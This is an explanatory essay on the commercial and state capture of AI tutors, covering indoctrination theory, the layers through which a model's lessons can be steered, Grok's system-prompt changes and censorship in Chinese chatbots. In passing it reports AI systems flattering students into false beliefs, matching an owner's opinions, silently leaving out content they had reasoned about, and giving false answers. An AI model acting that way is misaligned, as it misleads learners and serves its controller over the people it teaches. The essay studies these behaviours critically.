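# Who controls AI tutors and curricula: the risks of commercial and state capture, and the safeguards

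## What would it mean for an AI tutor or curriculum to be captured?

An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to explain things to a student, ask questions and give feedback directly. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. By predicting one word after another, it can write an essay, a worked sum or an answer to a child's question. Teaching by computer goes back to the "computer assisted instruction" of the 1960s and 1970s, but a tutor built on a language model composes each reply during the conversation.

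Few organisations can afford to build the most capable models. *Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024), a policy brief from the National Education Policy Center, predicted that the vast majority of applications would run on models from a few corporations. AI tutors have spread quickly. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025) describes a child in Ghana practising algebra with a tutor on WhatsApp. According to Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026), New Mexico required pupils from kindergarten to second grade to learn reading skills from an AI avatar called Amira.

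Other school software writes lessons, quizzes and worksheets for teachers, who can correct or discard a draft before any pupil sees it. An AI tutor's words go straight to the student. Both kinds of software can be biased, but a teacher who knows the subject has at least one chance to catch the bias in a lesson plan.

### Slant, manipulation and capture

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a tutor about a strike at a textile mill a century ago. The tutor gives the date, the number of workers who walked out, the orders the mill lost, the windows broken and the terms on which work resumed. All of this is true, but the tutor leaves out that the workers struck because the owners had cut wages and the machines had maimed people.

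That lesson has a slant, meaning a consistent lean in selection, emphasis or wording, even if every stated fact is true. A slant can be unplanned. If a model's ordinary answers lean in a direction that no user or operator asked for, the lean is a latent bias. It may come from the model's training text, or from choices its developer made for other reasons.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often without the person noticing. Philosophers disagree about a more precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one influential view, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The mill lesson fits this definition, since a pupil who has never heard of the wage cut cannot notice that it is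 missing. The entry also allows that merely choosing which accurate information to present might manipulate. It notes the objection that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are hard to miss. By that reasoning, a tutor that shamed a student into agreement would also be manipulative.

An AI tutor or curriculum is captured when its controller steers it towards the controller's own interests and away from those of students and the public. The controller is the company, ministry or other body that can change what an AI tutor says or which lessons it gives. Political scientists similarly call a regulator captured when it has come to serve the industry it regulates. An accidental slant in a lesson is a fault, but it is not capture. A company could also capture a curriculum without influencing anyone's opinions, for instance by arranging the lessons so that pupils need its other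 products to finish them.

### Four accounts of indoctrination

Critics of schools often first accuse them of indoctrination, a word whose meaning has changed. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, notes that a 1901 dictionary defined it as instruction. In 1909 the educationist Elwood Cubberley wrote approvingly of implanting Anglo-Saxon ideas of law and order in immigrants' children. Lang attributes the change to John Dewey and the Progressive education movement, who objected that implanting beliefs denied children the chance to judge for themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *Liberal Education’s Antidote to Indoctrination*, a conservative account, attributes it instead to the ideological training used by totalitarian regimes. Since the 1960s philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with indoctrination, and they have proposed four kinds of answer.

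Some judged indoctrination by the content of the lesson. In 1964, John Wilson made the rationality of the beliefs the deciding test, and Antony Flew soon accused Catholic schools of indoctrination. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022), an introductory essay, describes a popular version on which a teacher indoctrinates by teaching an ideology, meaning a worldview of connected values and rigid beliefs. By this test, the mill lesson is not indoctrination, because a date and a count of broken windows do not make an ideology. The facts may add up to the owners' view of the world, but if an implied outlook is enough, then lessons on why democracy is just also count. Ordinary civic education would then be indoctrination, which Ranalli finds counterintuitive. The philosopher Thomas Green saw that a teacher can also indoctrinate pupils with the truth without their knowing that it is true, and a test of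 content alone cannot identify such a case.

Accounts based on method handle the mill example better. Ben Spiecker's list of the indoctrinator's techniques, which Lang quotes, includes "smuggling away relevant evidence", which fairly describes what the tutor does. The student still reasons, but from only part of the evidence. Every lesson leaves out some evidence, though, so the account needs a standard of relevance. That standard is easy to apply here, since nobody can judge whether a strike was justified without knowing what it was for. It is harder to apply to a ten-minute lesson on the causes of a world war. Skilled indoctrinators can also satisfy a method test. A tutor could list each of the strikers' reasons and supply a rehearsed rebuttal to each. The student could then argue about the strike, as a believer drilled in answers to heretics can argue about God, but many people would still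 say she had been indoctrinated.

For Ivan Snook, indoctrination depends mainly on intention. The indoctrinator teaches so that pupils will believe something "regardless of the evidence". On this account, whether the mill lesson is indoctrination depends on facts that the pupil cannot see. It is indoctrination if a ministry ordered the omission to keep children hostile to unions, but a mistake if a filter against violent material removed the injuries. The pupil reads the same words and gets the same picture either way. *Another Look at Indoctrination* argues that attempts to make intention a necessary condition fail, and that the debate has neglected the learner's experience. The intention test is even harder to apply to software, because what a tutor says may result from hundreds of small decisions by people who never discussed the strike.

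The remaining test is the outcome. If the student later reads a striker's memoir and changes her mind, the tutor only misled her. If she dismisses the memoir, something worse has happened. *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) adds that the cause must be "epistemically insulating content", which includes the claim that it is reprehensible to take the alternatives seriously. The mill lesson does not meet this condition if it merely omits the strikers' side, but it would if the tutor added that only extremists defend them. *The Philosophy of Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2025) widens the list of causes, counting institutions and technological systems among the sources of closed-minded belief, "whether by accident or by design". On this broader account, a single omission matters little, but years of history lessons from one tutor with the same gaps might matter a good deal.

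The outcome account, which defines indoctrination as teaching that leaves students holding beliefs in a way that closes them to reasons and evidence, suits AI tutors best. It doesn't require guessing what a program intends, and researchers could in principle test for indoctrination by observing how students respond to contrary evidence. A known difficulty is that some closed-mindedness looks healthy, such as a child's refusal to take the flat-earth theory seriously. Ranalli's introductory essay allows that indoctrination of this sort can be harmless, while the book holds that indoctrination always wrongs the learner, even when the belief is true.

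Indoctrination and capture can therefore each occur without the other. A badly made tutor could close students' minds without benefiting anyone, and a controller could slant many lessons in its own favour while students remained willing to hear the other side, if they ever came across it.

### When choosing a curriculum is legitimate

Somebody always chooses what a school teaches, as the political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel argues in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), on the Blog of the APA. A primary teacher makes a choice whether she hangs a flag on the wall or leaves it bare. In Idaho, a teacher was reprimanded for a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here". A professor who drops Marx from a syllabus shapes her students' idea of political philosophy in ways they cannot yet examine. Pavel concludes that no neutral procedure will separate education from indoctrination, and that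 people who trade the accusation are avoiding the harder question of what schools ought to teach.

Much of this is right, and a tutor should not be criticised merely for selecting what to teach. But some influence being unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of a packed underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. That does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview. Similarly, a history course must leave things out, but whoever controls it may still do wrong in what they leave out and why.

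Elected governments have a real claim to make these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought it almost self-evident that the state should compel every child's education up to a certain standard, but warned that a general state education would mould people to be exactly alike. Amy Gutmann replied that a democracy should divide the authority among parents, citizens and professional teachers. Rob Reich would also give children a share, which would grow with their ability to decide for themselves. Philosophers no longer seem to defend a state monopoly, and many also deny that parents have an unlimited right to control what their children learn.

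The same entry describes a dispute about which questions a school may present as settled. Under one criterion, a question is open if it is live in political debate. Under another, an empirical claim is closed once the relevant experts have established it. The expert criterion works well for the mill case. A tutor should state what the owners did to wages as fact, because it is a matter of record. Pupils need that record to argue about whether the strike was justified, which remains open to debate.

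Capture differs from ordinary choice in whose interest the choice serves, whether outsiders can see it, and whether the people it affects can contest it with some chance of changing the result. For example, a ministry might publish a history standard that gives six weeks to the growth of factories and one to labour disputes. The course may be lopsided, but this is ordinary politics, because opponents can read the standard, teachers can add to it, and the next government can rewrite it. If the ministry also privately asked a supplier to have its tutor omit the strikers' reasons, parents could not object, because they would not know about the request. Openness alone is not enough, though. A government that has abolished elections can publish its full curriculum, and citizens who dislike it still have no way to change it.

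The requirement for New Mexico's reading avatar was public and parents are pushing back, so it looks so far like a contested policy rather than capture. A mandate of that kind may still be unwise, and it takes a decision away from families.

Whose interest is served is the hardest of these questions to judge, because every controller says it serves the children. People disagree deeply about what does serve them, as the debate over patriotism shows. William Galston and Eamonn Callan have defended teaching a somewhat mythologised national story, arguing that abstract ideals of justice rarely move people to act. Critics such as Harry Brighouse answer that a government that cultivates loyalty in its schools undermines its own legitimacy, presumably because it has helped to manufacture the support it later points to. A definition of capture won't settle that disagreement. It is easier to check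 whether a controller's choices are visible and whether people can contest them, and a controller that hides its choices gives some reason to doubt its claim about whom they benefit.

### How a tutor differs from a textbook

Textbooks have slants too, but a parent who suspects one can read the relevant chapter, whereas an AI tutor's account of a topic exists only in conversation. *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an essay in The American Mind, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, makes this contrast and adds that checking a model may take expertise that the average family lacks. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system may store and analyse everything a student types. The supplier can therefore know a great deal about a lesson that the child's own teacher never sees.

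A tutor also adapts to each student, so two classmates who ask about the strike may get different answers, and one child's transcript is weak evidence of what another was told. A critic can point to a slanted page in a textbook but needs many conversations to show that a tutor is slanted. Some of the variation has innocent causes. TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026) describes "pedagogical sycophancy", in which an overly agreeable tutor validates a student's false belief under pressure. A boy who repeats his uncle's opinion of trade unions may hear the tutor agree and phrase it better. This can happen without anyone having captured the tutor, but the resulting variation makes a deliberate slant harder to find.

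Whoever controls an AI tutor can also change it overnight for every user, by altering the model, its instructions or the lessons it draws on, while a printed book stays as it was when the school bought it. A developer can restore the missing wage cut just as quickly, whereas a textbook would carry the omission for years. The danger therefore lies mostly in changes that outsiders don't hear about.

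In a position paper drawing on other people's studies, Favero and colleagues write that students often accept an AI system's output because it is conversational, articulate and somewhat authoritative in tone. Textbooks have always had authority too, but this suggests that students will not necessarily be more suspicious of a chatty tutor than of a printed page.

Defenders of AI tutors have a good reply to much of this. Students can't question a textbook's account of the mill, but they can ask a tutor why the workers walked out, what the owner would have said to them, and where historians still disagree. A human teacher can answer questions too, but has only one set of opinions and must divide their time among thirty pupils. Favero and colleagues themselves think that generative AI could supply diverse and up-to-date materials suited to each learner, particularly where teachers are scarce.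 A slanted omission is therefore easier to correct in a tutor than in print, because the student's next question may reveal what was left out.

However, the reply holds only if the controller has left the tutor able to answer honestly and the student suspects that there is something to ask. The mill lesson is built so that she may not. The same paper warns that ready-made answers can encourage conformity and make students' thinking more uniform. Tutors can clearly offer more viewpoints, but this does not show how often children get them in practice.

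### The same fear from the left and the right

Truthout's *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control*, written from the left in 2025, imagines a pupil in 2030 who asks about critical race theory, an academic account of how racism works through law and institutions. The AI instructor says the subject is banned, then calls it a dangerous Marxist ideology. The essay warns of state and corporate power combined, citing state bans on teaching the theory, the Trump administration's plan for AI, and technology companies' record of removing political speech. It argues that earlier dictatorships needed a vast network of people to carry out their orders, and human teachers can refuse, whereas a government that controlled AI instruction would need only a few engineers and one update.

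The American Mind essay warns of capture by progressives. It argues that most public models lean left because they learn from internet writing that leans left, and that products built on them inherit the lean. A tutor could then gradually shape a child's outlook through "word choice, emphasis, and omission". The essay predicts political pressure for laws requiring "culturally responsive" or equitable AI, which would push the models further left. Its central argument about power, which is close to Truthout's, is that it is easier to force a handful of models to comply with a directive than to force every teacher. The essay broadly favours AI in education and concedes that the models may now be less ideological than some teachers.

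The companies have acknowledged part of the complaint from the right. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) quotes Meta's statement that all leading models have had problems with bias and "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, and notes that xAI has positioned its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Unlike The American Mind, the paper argues that the lean comes from the aims developers train into their models, which rest on values that correlate with left-leaning principles. A developer might correct a lean that comes from internet text as a defect in the data, but removing one that comes from these aims means changing what the developer wants the model to be, and either changing the aims or keeping them is a political decision.

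Both essays argue from what a controller could do, and neither measures how tutors have affected students' beliefs. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), a paper on testing the values of language models, says that the pedagogical values of AI tutors used by millions of children remain unmeasured. Terms such as "indoctrination" also call for some caution, since Ranalli contends that public accusations of indoctrination work as political propaganda and can encourage the same closed-mindedness that the accusers complain of.

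The two camps also mean different things by a fair tutor, and a tutor could pass the test one camp proposes but fail the other's. The American Mind wants each model tested annually, with questions that include how many genders there are. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, would bar any AI tool from a school district contract until it passes a test centred on the students whom digital tools have harmed before.

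## How could a controller change what a student is taught?

An AI tutor's answer depends on several layers of text and software, and different organisations control them. Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks her tutor why workers in Seattle held a general strike in February 1919. A full answer would say that shipyard workers wanted higher pay after wartime wage controls, that other unions stopped work for five days in sympathy, and that the mayor called it an attempted revolution. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) used this strike to test whether AI-written history shifts readers' views. Even accurate accounts had a modest effect, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*.

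A controller who wanted the student to hear only part of the story could intervene at any of seven layers. The speeds below are approximate.

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it can change | Could a teacher or parent see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's developer, and indirectly anyone who publishes a great deal of text online | Months, usually with a new model | No, unless the developer discloses its data |
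| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who retrains a model that is free to download | Days to months | Only by noticing different answers |
| System prompt | The developer or the company selling the tutor | Minutes | Only if the operator publishes the version in use |
| Approved sources | The tutor company, ministry or school | Minutes | Yes, if the supplier shows the list |
| Filters and refusals | The developer or the company running the service, often under a regulator's rules | Minutes for a list of banned words, longer for trained refusals | The student sees a refusal, but may not notice an evasive answer |
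| Student profile | The tutor company, with data from the school | Constantly, as the student works | Partly, but seldom the rules for using it |
| Tests and dashboards | Exam boards, ministries and tutor companies | A year or more for a public exam, overnight for a supplier's own score | The exam syllabus, yes; the supplier's scoring formula, seldom |

### Training data

Much of a language model's training text comes from web pages, so the tutor's account of the Seattle strike depends partly on whose accounts reached the web. If most came from newspapers hostile to the strike, the model will tend to repeat their view.

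Gaps in a model's training data can also affect what a student is taught. Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of censorship have left little about protests and other collective action in the Chinese-language text that developers use for training. A model trained on that text may give a student little information about a strike in Shenzhen, even if nobody told its developer to avoid the subject.

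Governments can also add text. *State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in May 2026, reports six linked studies of how this happens. The researchers began with China, where they could trace official wording. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

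The researchers compared these state-coordinated articles with about 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web. Over 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with the articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and was near the average for documents about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking official websites. According to the researchers, quoted in Princeton SPIA (2026), the same phrases circulate through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like part of the general background.

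OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose exactly what data their models were trained on, so the second study looked for evidence in the models' output. The researchers gave five of these companies' models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the models' training data.

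In the third study, an experiment, researchers further trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model whose original training included very little Chinese, on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web text. The scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

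This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the copies differed only in their training text. It does not show how much state media has changed any commercial model. The researchers added the articles at the end of training, when text probably has more influence than it does earlier, and they do not know how closely this resembles what companies do.

The fourth and fifth studies put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for prompts about other subjects. When a language model did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern held for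 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests that people made to ChatGPT in Chinese, half asked for text for school essays or work tasks.

Changing the language clearly changed the answers in these tests. Attributing this to state media is an inference, because ordinary writing in Chinese may also be more favorable to China than writing in English.

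The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This result is correlational, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. The evidence for this influence is persuasive, though its size in any given commercial model remains unknown.

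The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated the core studies on current ones. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was associated with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models had memorised far more of the state-media phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of the nine models in both languages.

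These tests covered leaders and institutions, not labour history, so they don't predict what a tutor would say about Seattle. But they suggest that two classmates who ask about their own governments in different languages could get different accounts without either family knowing.

### Post-training

In post-training, a developer shapes how the model behaves and what it declines to say, typically by rewarding some kinds of answers over others. If the people grading practice answers mark down anything that sounds partisan, the model may learn to explain the Seattle strike as the result of "tensions between workers and employers". That explanation is true, but it leaves out what the workers wanted. A teacher could not find a written instruction behind the omission, because post-training changes billions of numbers inside the model rather than a line of text.

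A tutor company or ministry can also retrain a model itself, without the developer, if the model is open-weight, meaning that others can download and run its trained parameters. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 partly because it fitted on a single graphics processor, and training it on a few thousand articles was enough to change its answers. A controller with modest means could presumably do the same with a national history course.

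### System prompts and the changes to Grok

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the student types anything. If the operator added an instruction to "describe labour disputes by their effect on the economy", the tutor could leave the workers' wages out of its answer about a shipyard dispute in every conversation from then on.

The clearest public record of an owner changing a working model's politics concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. El Salvador's government has since agreed to use Grok in public schools. In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without approval. On 14 May somebody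 changed it again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its policies, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process.

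By July the company was openly changing Grok's politics. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and the company instructed it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to instructions quoted by PolitiFact. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

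The New York Times tested these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May instructions, but under the 6 July instructions it said that data suggested the left had been linked to more violent incidents. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the instructions caused much of the lean.

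Musk could change Grok quickly but clumsily. Soon after the July instructions took effect, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and, as The Decoder reported, blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison then noticed that wording xAI had blamed appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, so a parent who had read every published version would not have seen it.

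Most companies published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Even a published prompt may be partisan without looking so at a glance. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes rewriting Grok 4's long prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview while keeping its structure and tone, for an experiment on detecting such changes.

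xAI has gone on selling Grok on its politics. In March 2026 Musk and the company promoted a test version of Grok 4.20 as less "politically correct" than its rivals, as Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported. Adults can choose a chatbot whose owner advertises its slant, but a pupil usually gets the one her school has bought.

### Approved sources

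A supplier can have its tutor search a chosen set of documents and give the relevant passages to the model before it answers. This keeps lessons close to the curriculum, and a school can inspect the list of documents more easily than the model. But if the list includes the mayor's speeches and a business history of Seattle and nothing from the unions, the tutor could cite a source for every sentence and still omit the unions' wage demand. To catch the omission, a parent would have to notice that a document was missing from the list.

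An owner can also write the reference work that a tutor draws on. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its own model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) reports that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, and that it has not reviewed users' suggested edits since around April. A tutor that searches the open web could pass on Grokipedia's account of a strike even if its supplier never chose Grokipedia as a source. Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral either. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research that found both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

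### Filters and refusals

A filter is a separate program that checks a question before the model receives it, or an answer before the student reads it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) located such filters in five Chinese chatbots. They sent the chatbots 80 sensitive queries in March 2025 and intercepted the traffic. They found that the chatbots' services blocked some questions, some answers and some web searches. Sometimes a chatbot wrote part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. If a tutor's supplier put "general strike" on a list of blocked phrases, a student who asked about general strikes would get an error or a change of subject, even though the model could have answered well.

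Models can also learn to refuse questions during post-training. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some replies were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

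Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models this way. Since 2023, rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many services to the public. The internet regulator says companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during a campaign it ran between April and July 2025. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS.

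Pan and Xu's comparison is observational and cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, but several details suggest they did. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive topics, and it was larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, dated from before the rules took effect.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models more precisely, using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed in little but the place names. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English-language requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented town. Kimi, one of the four, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in Chinese cities. The place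 name therefore caused the difference, although the experiment cannot show which part of the models' development produced this effect.

The result most relevant to a lesson about a strike is that the Chinese models refused requests to help organise others (60%) more often than requests to express a view (33%). They even refused requests to organise in support of the government (54%) more often than requests that criticised it without organising anyone (42%). Liu and colleagues did not test history questions, but their results suggest that a tutor built on one of these models would discuss the Seattle strike more readily than a recent one in Shanghai.

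An evasive answer is harder to notice than a refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers deflected the request, for instance by pointing to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek openly blocked only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics, but that its final answers omitted material from its written reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. A student who reads only the final answer would not know that anything had been left out.

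American models do this too. Those that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a set-up imitating ChatGPT refused some prompts about China's one-child policy. But models differ a good deal. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models helped with claims critical of China and with harmless political claims. For ten of them, the rate was less than ten percentage points lower for the claims critical of China, and Claude Opus 5 helped with those claims more often than with the harmless ones.

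### The student profile

A tutor that personalises lessons records details about each student, such as her reading level, her mistakes and the subjects that interest her. The software can add this record to the model's instructions. If the Seattle student's profile describes her as a weak reader, she may get two sentences about a pay dispute, while a stronger reader in the same class also learns why the other unions joined and why the mayor talked of revolution. Political differences like this can arise without anyone intending them. A controller could also create them deliberately, by writing a rule that uses a child's region, religion or home language to choose which version of the strike she hears.

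People fear political use of this layer, but it has not been documented. The usual chatbot tests would probably miss it. Ablove and colleagues opened a new chat for every query so that earlier messages could not affect the answer, which was sensible for their purpose. But a slant that depended on months of stored history would not show up in a new chat.

### Tests and dashboards

A controller can steer teaching without censorship by choosing what the software tests. A teacher may first learn how the strike lesson went from a dashboard showing that 80% of the class has "mastered" it. Suppose the questions behind that figure ask for the date, the number of strikers and the cost to local businesses. Software that picks each exercise to raise the score will then drill those facts. The student can still ask about wages and get an honest answer, but the next exercise will return her to the tested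 facts. A teacher whose own performance is judged by the dashboard has a reason to go along.

Whoever writes the test for an AI tutor has similar power, because they decide what counts as a fair answer. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of how China's regulator audits models for the rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. A developer that must pass that audit will train its model to give answers the regulator considers appropriate. American companies also write their own tests of political balance. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a score of 94% for Claude on its own evaluation of even-handedness. Anthropic's test doesn't have the force of the Chinese audit, since the regulator can shut a service down.

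### Telling deliberate steering from accident

If the tutor never mentions the shipyard workers' wages, the cause could be old newspapers in the training data, a cautious grader, an instruction from a ministry, a missing document or a badly chosen quiz. The tutor's answer would read the same whichever of these was the cause.

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Although this looked like an order from Musk, The Decoder reported that the official system prompt contained no such instruction and called for sources representing all sides. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model had inferred that it came from xAI and searched for the company's views in order to match them. If this account is right, the model served its owner's interests without anyone ordering it to. The company added an instruction requiring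 independent analysis.

By contrast, somebody plainly made the February and May changes on purpose, but xAI maintains that the company did not. Outsiders cannot check whether an employee acted alone, and a company that had ordered such a change would have good reason to give the same explanation.

Grokipedia also looks less partisan on closer study than it does at first. Koch and Posztos compared its biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates which side the writer of a sentence supports. Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. However, Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's with a politician's own conservatism, so its biographies of the most liberal politicians read as more liberal than Wikipedia's, possibly because the model writes about each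 politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily got no detectable extra help. The software cannot reliably tell endorsing a position from describing it, and the study does not show that xAI is neutral, but it is some evidence against the suspicion that Grokipedia favours Musk's allies.

Comparisons like these can narrow down where a slant enters, but they rarely reveal why, because the reasons lie in a company's or ministry's internal records. A slant that began by accident can also become deliberate. Waight and colleagues think that state media has so far influenced models mostly by accident, and warn that governments that notice the effect may start writing material to produce it. An accidental slant in a tutor could likewise become capture if the company learned that its lessons left out the wage demand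 and kept them that way because a large customer preferred it.

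## Does controlling what is taught change what people believe?

Changing what schools teach can change what students believe years later. The changes in belief researchers have measured are mostly modest and stay close to the subjects the lessons cover, and some attempts to change beliefs have failed or backfired. This evidence comes from schools that used textbooks and human teachers. Experiments with AI have found changes of a similar size, but nearly all tested adults, usually minutes after a single exposure.

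A government that rewrites its curriculum often changes much else in the same years, so a difference between students before and after is weak evidence that the curriculum changed their beliefs. The best studies use natural experiments, in which an accident of timing gave otherwise similar students different lessons.

### China's politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high-school politics course, a few provinces at a time. The government openly intended the course to shape students' outlook. One of the textbook's authors said that it would "influence an entire generation of young people".

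Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Curriculum and Ideology* by surveying nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had gone to school in 29 provinces. In a province that had just switched textbooks, students who started high school one year apart had studied entirely different books. The researchers in effect compared those neighbouring year groups, then subtracted any difference between the same year groups in provinces where the book had stayed the same. This removes lasting differences between provinces and nationwide changes in young people's outlook. Most of what remains is probably the effect of the book.

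Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were about 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. On the median question, the new course persuaded 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view. An earlier study had put this persuasion rate at 3–8% for Fox News.

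The students knew that the Party was involved in the course, and they could find other views online. Even so, the effects were not significantly weaker among students who followed foreign media. Peking University's students have a reputation for liberal views, so the book may have had more influence elsewhere. But they also excelled at school, and may have learned the book's content more thoroughly than most students would.

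The book very probably changed some attitudes, rather than only teaching students which answers to give. The researchers took most of their questions from ordinary social surveys, and no exam had asked students how far they trusted officials. The answers covered the whole scale, and many students rated the police or local government poorly. Trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not rise, so the book had not simply made students more trusting. A bigger weakness is that only 18.6% of the students invited to the online survey completed it. When the researchers later surveyed 347 students who had not completed it, the effects ran in the same direction in 8 of 12 categories, but their exact sizes remain uncertain.

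Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can indoctrinate students effectively. Their survey measured what students believed, but not whether they had closed their minds to contrary evidence. Some of the change may also have come from learning facts, which is hard to separate from being influenced. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. A student who learned this could reasonably decide that China is more democratic than they had thought.

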